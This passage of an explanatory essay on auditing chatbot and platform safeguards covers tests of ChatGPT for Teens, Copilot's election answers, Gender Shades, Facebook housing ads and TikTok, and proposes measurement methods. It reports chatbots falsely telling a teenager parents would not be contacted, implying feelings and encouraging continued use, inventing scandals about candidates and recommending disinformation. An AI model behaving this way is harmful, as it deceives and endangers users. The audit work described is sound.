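To test age prediction, the Institute used several accounts with a stated age of 19. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, mentioning things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT's answers took this into account, but OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

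According to Fried, OpenAI replied that its system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict an age, and that users get extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. If so, the Institute's one-week test covered only half the time the system might need. The test shows that a week of strong hints was not enough, but it does not support the Institute's warning that such teenagers "may never get the Teens experience". Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues on the Institute's behalf that a week is too long for a child to spend in the adult version.

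The testers were also only posing as teenagers. OpenAI's signals include how long an account has existed and when its owner uses it, and a new account that sends dozens of prompts a day may not resemble a real 13-year-old's. If the testers were adults, leaving them in the adult version was the correct result on the grid. The experiment measured whether childish topics and a stated age trigger a switch from the adult version, and can't be used to estimate how often real teenagers are wrongly given that version.

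Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what counts as stating an age. The August announcement promised automatic placement for users who "state their age is between 13 and 17". Read literally, that includes someone who writes "I'm 13" in a chat. But OpenAI's January text refers to teenagers who give their age when they sign up, which is probably what it meant in August too. If so, the test is evidence of a weak safeguard rather than a broken promise, although many parents would not expect the distinction.

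The dispute over interim protection is easier to settle. The Institute saw no new safeguards appear during the week, but that would also be true if OpenAI had applied them from the start. OpenAI doesn't run age prediction on adults who have verified their age. An adult tester could therefore send the same harmless but age-restricted requests from a verified account and a new unverified one. If OpenAI's description is right, the unverified account should get more cautious answers.

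Researchers could measure wrongful admission directly by asking consenting families whose teenagers already use ChatGPT to report the age category in the account settings. The sample should include accounts that are more than two weeks old and list an adult's age. The measured rate might still be too low because the sample would miss teenagers who hide their accounts from their parents.

The same survey could find adults who have been placed in the teenage version. In January, OpenAI promised that these adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access with a selfie. According to its current help page, verification is not available for every account, and some countries require a government document. Researchers could record how many of these adults can start the check, how many pass, and how long they wait.

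### Alerts to parents

The Institute tested the alerts in two ways. In a dedicated experiment, testers linked more than a dozen new, free accounts to parents' accounts and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. They played four invented teenagers, one at risk of suicide, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. All the conversations included explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert.

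Four alerts did arrive during the Institute's broader tests, which ran for weeks:

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

The figures in the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) don't give a failure rate for alerts. Nearly half of the prompts did not warrant even a crisis resource, and many of the others may have called for a doctor's advice rather than an urgent message to a parent. OpenAI also never promised a separate alert for every worrying message. It would be better to count conversations than prompts, with clinicians deciding beforehand which conversations should lead to an alert.

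#### Does an account need a history?

The Institute concluded that alerts appear to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. Its results fit that explanation, but the accounts also differed in other ways. Those that produced alerts were paid accounts that had existed for weeks, which gave linking plenty of time to take effect, while the new accounts were free. Any conversation about eating disorders before 10 September also took place too early to trigger the new alerts.

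OpenAI's main objection is about the linking delay. It told NPR that the researchers "didn't wait long enough" (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). Tech Times UK quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that linking is often much quicker but can take several hours because the company checks that it is connecting a teenager to the right adult. The representative added that, once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. OpenAI's help page does not include this deadline.

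The Institute reports that OpenAI disclosed the delay while reviewing a draft of the assessment, then added it to the help page. If so, the testers did not overlook a published condition, but results from accounts that had not finished linking are still poor evidence of how the feature works once linking is complete.

Some of the new accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours or so that OpenAI described to the Institute. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR that there were "several". If OpenAI sent alerts in nine out of ten clear cases, the rate in the testable claim earlier, the chance of getting none from three independent accounts would be one in a thousand. This is strong evidence against such a high rate, provided that three hours was long enough and no shared problem blocked all three alerts. The Institute should publish the linking time, conversation date and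 topic for each account so readers can check.

The evidence therefore shows only that some explicit conversations produced no alert on accounts that should have finished linking. The claim that an account's history affects alerts remains a plausible guess. To test it, researchers could create accounts of the same age and subscription, link them all for a week, and fill half with homework conversations and the other half with conversations on sensitive topics. They would then make the same disclosure on every account. If history matters, the homework accounts should produce fewer alerts.

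Using invented teenagers could bias this test in either direction. OpenAI's reviewers might dismiss a scripted conversation because it doesn't read like a real child's messages, but real teenagers may also be less explicit and so harder to detect. On one linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT said it would not contact the teenager's parents. That answer was false regardless of any bias in the test, because OpenAI's alert system can notify them.

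### Help in a crisis

Of the 390 different mental-health prompts in both rounds, three child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 warranted a crisis resource. The share of ChatGPT's answers that offered each kind of help changed as follows:

| Answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
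| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute emphasised that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. It had missed almost as many before, and a change of three points in 201 prompts could easily be chance. The falls in hotlines and professional referrals are larger. If the prompts were independent, the 95 per cent interval for each fall would run from about 1 to 19 points, but many prompts belonged to longer conversations, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

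The averages also combine increases and decreases. Hotline mentions fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression and from 88 to 77 per cent for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for substance use. More referrals are not always better. ChatGPT provided a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the experts judged that none of them needed one.

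These results don't establish that teen mode made the answers worse. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. ChatGPT's replies also became about half as long, which might have happened on adult accounts too. Running the same prompts on adult accounts would have helped to separate the effect of teen mode from that of a model change, but the Institute did not do this.

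OpenAI answered that its own, larger dataset showed more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users during the period. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's total could have risen if more teenagers used ChatGPT when school resumed, or if OpenAI identified more users as teenagers. To answer the Institute, OpenAI would need to report the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

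The evidence supports the conclusion that hotline mentions fell on this set of prompts, but not a conclusion about all teenagers or about the cause. A missing hotline doesn't break a specific promise, because the Institute, not OpenAI, set the 95 per cent threshold. The increase in advice to involve a trusted adult fits OpenAI's stated aim of encouraging support in the real world. The fall in hotline mentions is harder to reconcile with the announcement's general claim of "stronger built-in safety protections".

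### Roleplay, friendship and time limits

ChatGPT refused all the explicitly sexual or romantic roleplay that testers requested, both before and after the new version launched. OpenAI kept that promise, though the refusals can't be attributed to the new version. However, ChatGPT sometimes played a romantic partner when the request was less explicit. It also continued violent scenes in the first person, which OpenAI's published rules for under-18s prohibit even without graphic detail.

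ChatGPT did worse on the promise not to imply feelings. The Institute sent 168 prompts about friendship and development from accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. In most cases, the answers were functionally identical. When asked for its favourite colour, ChatGPT answered "Probably deep blue". When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me". A change of model wouldn't undermine this finding, because the answers conflict with a current rule. However, the examples don't show how often such answers occur.

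Some weaknesses in the learning tools do not violate the wording of OpenAI's commitments. With study mode off, a reminder to use it appeared in 91 per cent of homework tests, as OpenAI had announced. ChatGPT then completed the assignment all 80 times, up from about 80 per cent of the time before the launch. OpenAI had promised to redirect teenagers to study mode, but had not promised to withhold the answer if they declined.

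OpenAI says Quiet Hours block access to ChatGPT. They worked in ordinary use, but the Institute found that a teenager could get round them. This breaks the promise if a parent could reasonably expect the block to stop a determined child, which seems reasonable for a control designed to keep teenagers off ChatGPT at night.

Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in conversations with more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts in separate chats. OpenAI promised reminders without stating how often they would appear, so the test shows only that they are rare.

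OpenAI also objected more generally that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The linking delay is a good reason to discount some of the alert results, but not the answers about friendship. Critics can also question the Institute's independence. ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. This funding might make the group more lenient towards OpenAI or harsher towards a funder's competitor, while its campaigning gives it an interest in finding problems. The Institute says that funders have no control over its results, but it would be more convincing if another group repeated the tests and found the same thing.

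An earlier test offers only limited confirmation because it predates the version launched in August. Zhu ran the test for the Family Online Safety Institute using a simulated teenager's account, and *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports gaps in age checks, delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* dates the test to November 2025.

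### Regional blocks

Access can also depend on where someone is. In a study of moderation, Lipphardt and colleagues found that only three of the eight API models they studied were available through connections that appeared to come from Russia. This is evidence from outside the companies that access differs by region, but it doesn't show which models people living in Russia can use, because a company may check a user's phone number, payment card or registered country as well as their internet address.

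Researchers could test this more directly by recruiting residents of a blocked country and a permitted one. On the same days, both groups would try to register for the official service and send a harmless question, using accurate details and their ordinary connections, and record whether they succeeded. Travellers from each country could repeat the test abroad to help show whether access depends on residence or location. The researchers should check local law before asking anyone to try a blocked service, and repeat failed attempts in case an outage caused them.

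The rate of wrongful admission is the share of people covered by the block who can use the service, and the rate of wrongful exclusion is the share of eligible people who can't. Because companies often launch features in stages, the plan should also record the promised date for each country. Notebookcheck found that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI's help page still described age prediction in the EU as coming within weeks, the same timetable it had given in January. If a tester in Paris had found no age check that day, the reason would have been the delayed launch rather than a software failure.

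Staged launches can also give testers a comparison group. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that ChatGPT for Teens would not be fully available in Australia until 8 September. The Institute could have used teenage accounts there that had not yet received the new version for comparison during its first two weeks of tests after the launch.

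### Identity checks

OpenAI uses the company Persona to verify adults' ages. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both. The Institute's tests don't measure how accurate these checks are, because ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their ages.

Researchers can lawfully measure how often an age check wrongly excludes adults by asking adults to complete it with their own faces and documents. They should include people just over 18, older adults, and people with different kinds of identification. For each person, they would record whether the check was available, what it required, whether it succeeded, and when the account changed, which OpenAI tells users can take up to an hour after verification. People without suitable documents should count in the results, since leaving them out would make the system look more accessible than it is.

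It is harder to test whether the check wrongly admits minors, because someone under 18 has to attempt it. Testers should not use forged or borrowed documents. With permission from OpenAI and Persona, consent from teenagers and their parents, and an ethics review, researchers could have teenagers take the selfie check honestly and count how many it classifies as adults. They should report results by age, since mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult is a smaller error than mistaking a 13-year-old for one. Outsiders still could not verify that Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, as it promises.

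### Paid and restricted features

A payment tier is simpler to test because the company already knows who has paid. A tester can buy each subscription, send the same requests on the same day, and compare the features with the company's published list. Several accounts per tier would help reveal a staged rollout. Wrongful exclusion here means a customer doesn't get a feature they paid for.

Some companies reserve powerful cybersecurity and biology features, which are more sensitive, for people they have vetted, as Anthropic does through its verification programmes. In the grid, the true trait is then whether someone meets the published criteria, the declared trait is what they write in their application, and the version received is ordinary or expanded access.

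To measure wrongful exclusion, researchers could recruit professionals whom an independent panel has judged to meet the company's criteria. The professionals would apply truthfully, and the researchers would record how many the company approves and how long each decision takes. Comparing these results by country and employer could show whether the company favours large institutions, although the panel would need to account for real differences in the applicants' work.

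Once the company approves some testers for restricted features, they can send the same harmless requests as people with ordinary accounts. A cybersecurity test might use a deliberately flawed practice program on the tester's own computer, while a biology test could use routine laboratory questions. The company should confirm which features approval unlocks, so that testers don't mistake an unrestricted task for a failed control.

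Outsiders can use harmless tasks to check whether ordinary accounts have access to a restricted feature. They should not invent credentials or request dangerous biological instructions to find out how often a company wrongly grants access. Submitting applications from unqualified people requires the company's authorisation. With it, an inspector could submit marked test applications, count how many the vetting staff approve, and cancel any access before anyone uses it.

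## Reporting the result and what companies did next

The Youth AI Safety Institute did not learn that ChatGPT can take hours to link a parent's account to a teenager's until OpenAI reviewed a draft of the institute's assessment. Contacting the company before publication can reveal such a problem while there is still time to rerun the test.

### From finding to publication

Before contacting anyone, the tester repeats a sample of the tests, including some that the product passed. Repeating only the failures would make the product look better than it is. If a chatbot gets a question wrong half the time and fails it on Monday, it has a 50% chance of passing on Tuesday without any change to the product.

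A second person then tries to reproduce the result from the written instructions, using their own account and device. If they get a very different result, the instructions may leave out something important, such as a setting. Outsiders can repeat the work later only if the tester publishes enough detail. *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022) criticises the Wall Street Journal for not describing exactly which experiments it ran in a 2021 investigation of TikTok.

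The tester then sends the company a letter with the testable claim, the dated text of the commitment, the counts and a few complete transcripts. The tester should ask whether the feature was live on the test dates and whether the company reads its commitment differently. The letter should not include prompts reserved for a retest or identify accounts that the tester still needs.

The letter also needs a deadline. On 19 December 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent *Gender Shades*, their audit of face-analysis software, to the three companies it covered. The New York Times reported the results about seven weeks later, on 9 February 2018. A company may need only a week or two to check a missing link, but it needs longer to deal with a flaw that strangers could exploit. Common Sense Media completes its assessments whether or not the company responds, so a company can't block publication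 by keeping quiet.

Some companies change the product before the deadline. The tester should rerun a fixed set of prompts shortly before publication and report both results with their dates. The earlier failure still belongs in the report because it affected people who used the product at the time. When Buolamwini presented *Gender Shades* in February 2018, IBM had already updated its software, and she showed the new results alongside the old ones.

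Readers need the prompts and grading instructions to judge the result. For prompts that would help someone misuse the product, the tester can publish only the category, the number of tests and the failure rate. Prompts reserved for a retest also stay private. To prove later that nobody altered the reserved list, the tester can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list. Changing a single character would produce a different code.

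Publishing an audit's results can affect a retest. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes a second round of questions to Microsoft's Bing Chat about allegations against politicians. The chatbot repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's own press release about Bing Chat's errors, among other sources. A tester who uses a chatbot with web search should therefore check whether its answers draw on coverage of the audit.

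### Wording the conclusion

The stronger the wording, the more evidence the tester needs.

| Wording | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot failed 12 of 40 tests between 3 and 7 June" | Saved transcripts and a grading rule fixed in advance |
| "The chatbot fails on about 30 per cent of requests like these" | A random sample from a stated sampling frame, a margin of error and a check on the graders |
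| "The product does not do what the company says" | A dated commitment that covers the product, users and places in the test, and failures that chance, a staged rollout or a tester's mistake can't explain |
| "The company knew" | Internal records or an admission |

If a promise was absolute, like the one about Sora's metadata, one verified exception is enough to support the third wording. For most promises, that wording requires a failure rate well above what a fair reading allows.

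In 2023 AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics went further than their evidence when they wrote that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling to fix the problem". They had rerun only a handful of prompts about a month after warning the company, and some answers had improved. Outsiders also can't observe whether a company is unwilling. They could have written that Bing Chat was still inventing scandals a month after Microsoft said it had made corrections, which would have been hard to dispute.

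The company's reply should appear next to the finding it disputes. If the company raises a testable objection, such as a delay in linking accounts, the tester can test it and publish that result too.

### Telling whether an audit made a difference

To judge whether an audit caused an improvement, a researcher can compare the companies it named with similar ones it did not.

A change two weeks after a company receives the findings is stronger evidence that the audit led to it than a change a year later, especially if the company mentions the audit when it announces the change. A later retest with new prompts shows whether the improvement lasted.

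### Face-analysis companies before and after

The best-known study of this kind is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which followed up *Gender Shades*. In May 2017, for *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, identified the gender of members of parliament from their photographs. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added software from Amazon and Kairos.

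The table shows how often each company's software made a mistake:

| Company | In the first audit? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
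| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three audited companies' software improved most for the group the audit had highlighted. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. None of the companies had received the test photographs, so they could not have trained their software on them, although the paper explained how to assemble a similar set.

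The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody tested them in 2017. They may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Kairos is also an imperfect control because its founder had publicly responded to *Gender Shades*. The evidence that the audit influenced the companies is therefore mainly the timing and what IBM and Microsoft wrote.

IBM's own figures show why an independent retest matters. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, but the retest found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the results in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident.

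The improvement also did not extend to every use of face recognition. In 2019 NIST examined 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. To fix its data, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs, but it did so without the consent of the people in them.

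### Copilot and election questions

Microsoft's chatbot, first called Bing Chat and later Copilot, has an unusually long record of tests. From August to October 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked it about elections in Switzerland and two German states. Helming reports in *Microsoft's Bing Chat* that nearly 30 per cent of the answers contained factual errors. Some gave the wrong election date, and in others the chatbot made up scandals about candidates and attributed them to real news outlets.

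In early October the researchers sent Microsoft six of the prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that it had "corrected some of the answers the report cites as examples". The researchers then reran those prompts and some they had not shared.

Bing Chat now reported polls correctly in two answers. This is weak evidence of a fix, because a chatbot that got such a question wrong half the time would still give two correct answers in a row one time in four. Its answers about Telegram changed more clearly. Before the warning, it had recommended four channels for Swiss election news, three of them extremist or with extremist tendencies; afterward, it answered the German question three times with the same refusal in English. On a scandal about the Bavarian politician Hubert Aiwanger, it answered the shared prompt correctly but refused to answer an unshared one. It still listed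 Swiss candidates under the wrong cantons, and it invented a story in two of three answers about alleged corruption.

The European Commission called the findings highly relevant to the Digital Services Act. In March 2024 it sent questions about generative AI to Bing, Google Search and six social platforms, with answers on elections due by 5 April (Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024)). On 17 May it gave Microsoft ten days to answer a legally binding request for internal documents and data (the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024)).

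The Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur and AI Forensics found that chatbots suggested disinformation as a campaign strategy. Copilot, for example, proposed spreading false information about the EU through anonymous channels. IO+'s *AI chatbots from major tech companies caught recommending disinformation* reports that Microsoft then adjusted Copilot and Google restricted Gemini. Romano and colleagues attribute the chatbots' new refusals to both the investigations and the Commission's request.

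Later tests checked how far those refusals had spread. *Inconsistent and Unreliable* (Weinmann and Allen, 2025) describes two rounds of testing by the research group Democracy Reporting International. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* covers three German state elections in September 2024.

| Date | Election | What Copilot did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
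| June 2024 | European Parliament | Refused in English but still made errors in other languages | Weinmann and Allen |
| July 2024 | European Parliament | Refused about half of the queries in ten languages | Romano and colleagues |
| August 2024 | German states | Blocked about 35% of questions | AlgorithmWatch |
| September 2024 | German states | Blocked about 80% of questions | AlgorithmWatch |
| January 2025 | German parliament | Refused all 30 questions about the electoral process | Weinmann and Allen |

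The rise from 35 to 80 per cent is the best evidence that an audit changed Copilot. AlgorithmWatch sent the companies its findings about the 1 September elections in Thuringia and Saxony, then used the Brandenburg election three weeks later to look for changes. It found changes by Microsoft but none by Google or OpenAI. But it had tested Copilot through the chatbot itself and the other companies' models through APIs, so it would have missed any new safeguard in the ChatGPT or Gemini apps.

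Copilot still refused unevenly. It blocked most questions about the voting process, but blocked some questions about parties or candidates as little as 2 per cent of the time. Invented stories about candidates had been among the most damaging errors in 2023, so the safeguard was weakest where a mistake could most harm a particular person. But a manual check found clear errors in only about 5 to 10 per cent of the answers Copilot did give. The questions differed from those in 2023, so this is only a rough sign that its answers had become more accurate.

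### Facebook's housing advertisements

In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at house hunters and excluded people whom Facebook classed as having an "affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. US law bans housing advertisements that express a racial preference. In February 2017 Facebook announced new safeguards, including software to identify housing advertisements.

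ProPublica tested those safeguards in November 2017. It bought dozens of advertisements for rental homes and asked Facebook not to show them to groups such as African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every one within minutes, then apologised for what it called a failure of enforcement. Without this second test, readers might reasonably have assumed that the announced safeguards worked.

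The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in March 2018 after running their own tests. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to create a separate system for housing, job and credit advertisements, in which advertisers could not target people by age, gender or postcode. It also agreed to let the groups test whether the system worked.

The settlement dealt mainly with the choices that Facebook gave advertisers. In 2019, researchers found that Facebook's own software could show housing ads to racially different audiences even when the advertiser had not asked for this. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to change how it delivered housing ads, with an independent reviewer checking its compliance. This agreement came almost six years after ProPublica's first test.

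### TikTok after the Wall Street Journal's investigation

In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok quickly filled the feeds of the newspaper's automated accounts with videos on a single subject. One account, posing as a 24-year-old from Kentucky, watched videos about sadness and depression twice and others once. After 36 minutes and 224 videos, 93 per cent of the videos TikTok showed it were about depression.

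Aarne tried to repeat this in November 2021, using a connection through Atlanta. In almost six hours, TikTok showed the new account only two videos about depression, the first after about 700 videos. Accounts in Finland with interests in politics, school or frisbee golf also received little or no personalisation. In December TikTok announced that it was diversifying its recommendations and testing ways to avoid showing too many similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting.

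Aarne concludes that the newspaper's investigation probably led TikTok to change its system. The topics in the announcement support this, but the replication is weaker evidence. It was a single session on TikTok's website by a user who was not logged in, because TikTok had asked for a US phone number. The test accounts also watched for hours without a break, which TikTok's software may have treated as unusual. If TikTok had mainly reduced harmful clusters, the frisbee golf account should still have been shown more frisbee golf. TikTok may have reduced personalisation in general, or its software may not have responded to these accounts as it would to ordinary users.

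Even if the investigation caused the change, it may not have helped the people it was about. Aarne points out that someone looking for depressing videos can still follow the accounts that post them, and that a more varied feed may make it harder for people with harmless niche interests to find each other.

### Denial, silence and narrow fixes

Companies often dispute audits, and their objections are sometimes valid. In August 2024 AlgorithmWatch collected more than 100,000 answers about the German state elections. According to Marsh (2024), *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, Google replied that ordinary users reach Gemini through its app or website, and that it could not reproduce the API results there. AlgorithmWatch later agreed that Gemini's website was extremely effective at blocking election questions. The errors in the API's answers still mattered to developers building products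 on it.

Microsoft's reply to the first Copilot audit was less convincing. The company advised people to choose the "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but Bing Chat's homepage still used "Balanced" by default, so the safeguard did little for users who didn't know to switch it on.

Other companies don't comment on the results. In 2024 the news-rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 570 prompts about Russian disinformation, and 152 of the answers repeated a false claim without a disclaimer. None of the ten companies responded when a human rights group asked them to comment (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that ten companies also didn't respond when NewsGuard asked them to comment on an audit it did a year later.

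A company may change its product without responding publicly to a test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of them rejected the premise. NPR used NewsGuard's fact-checks to assess the answers, but its questions and the models differed from those in 2024, so the results can't show whether NewsGuard's audits contributed to the improvement.

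After the BBC studied how four AI assistants answered questions about the news, a larger group of broadcasters ran a second study. The broadcasters reported some improvements, but Gemini still had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its responses, according to DW.

A company may correct only the cases that an audit found. After Microsoft's first corrections, WIRED asked Copilot about the 2024 US election and got answers suggesting that the corrections did not apply worldwide (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft's AI chatbot allegedly replies to elections questions with misinformation*). Google told Euronews that it had restricted Gemini's election answers in all ten languages of a Democracy Reporting International study. The match between the languages suggests that the study influenced Google, but testers should also try languages that the study left out.

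Companies sometimes break the same promise again. The Markup, a news site that collected data from volunteers' Facebook feeds, reported in June 2021 that Facebook was still recommending political groups after repeatedly promising to stop. That September, The Markup reported that a change to Facebook's news feed blocked outside monitors from collecting data. Companies can also suspend or sue testers, which makes retesting harder.

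A company can also close the gap between its commitments and its product's behavior by promising less, as OpenAI did with Sora's visible watermarks and its alerts to parents. No public evidence shows that audits caused either change, but a tester who checks only the current wording could mistake a weaker promise for a better product.

### After the 2026 audits of Grok and ChatGPT for Teens

Neither of the two most prominent audits of 2026 has yet led to a clear improvement in the product. X announced its limits on Grok before Reuters published its tests, during an investigation by the British regulator Ofcom, so the tests did not prompt those limits. The lower rate in Reuters' second round may have been chance.

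OpenAI's clearest response to the assessment of ChatGPT for Teens was to add a warning to its help page, which does not make the alerts more reliable. No public retest appears to have followed by early December. The prompts about friendship would be a good place to start one. The launch hardly affected the answers to those prompts, so a clear difference now would suggest that OpenAI had changed something since, though it would not show why.

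### Publicity or regulators

The face-analysis companies improved without a regulator ordering them to. *Gender Shades* named three competitors together, which gave each a commercial reason not to come last. Publicity was less effective with Facebook, whose first safeguard failed ProPublica's second test. Facebook created the separate advertising system only after civil rights groups sued over the problem that journalists had exposed.

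Microsoft faced both kinds of pressure over Copilot at the same time. The Commission sent its March 2024 questions to Microsoft and Google but not to OpenAI. By that summer, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots refused many election questions, while OpenAI's kept answering them. This suggests that pressure from regulators had an effect. But X also received the questions, and its chatbot Grok was still answering questions about the electoral process in January 2025.

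The kinds of changes companies made may also hint at whose advice they followed. In April 2024 Democracy Reporting International recommended that chatbots refuse questions about voting procedures. The Commission's guidelines that month instead stressed reliable sources and links to official sites. Microsoft and Google chose refusals, while the answers that Weinmann and Allen collected from ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity generally included official links or advice to consult official sites. These patterns don't prove who influenced whom, and Google had already announced in December 2023, before the Commission sent its questions, that it would restrict election answers.

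These cases fit the idea that publicity can get a company to correct a problem quickly when the fix is cheap, while changes to a profitable system need legal pressure. There are too few cases to establish this, and they are unrepresentative because people remember the audits that seemed to work. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) found 62 published audits of public algorithms, most of which are far less famous than *Gender Shades*. Some audits find no serious problem, so the company has nothing to fix. Others may lead to quiet changes that nobody outside the company connects to the audit.

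To estimate how often audits lead companies to improve their products, researchers would have to list each audit when it is published, before anyone knows the outcome, and retest every product after a fixed period, such as a year. The list should include audits that companies ignored. It should also include products that were not audited, so that researchers don't credit audits with improvements that would have happened anyway.
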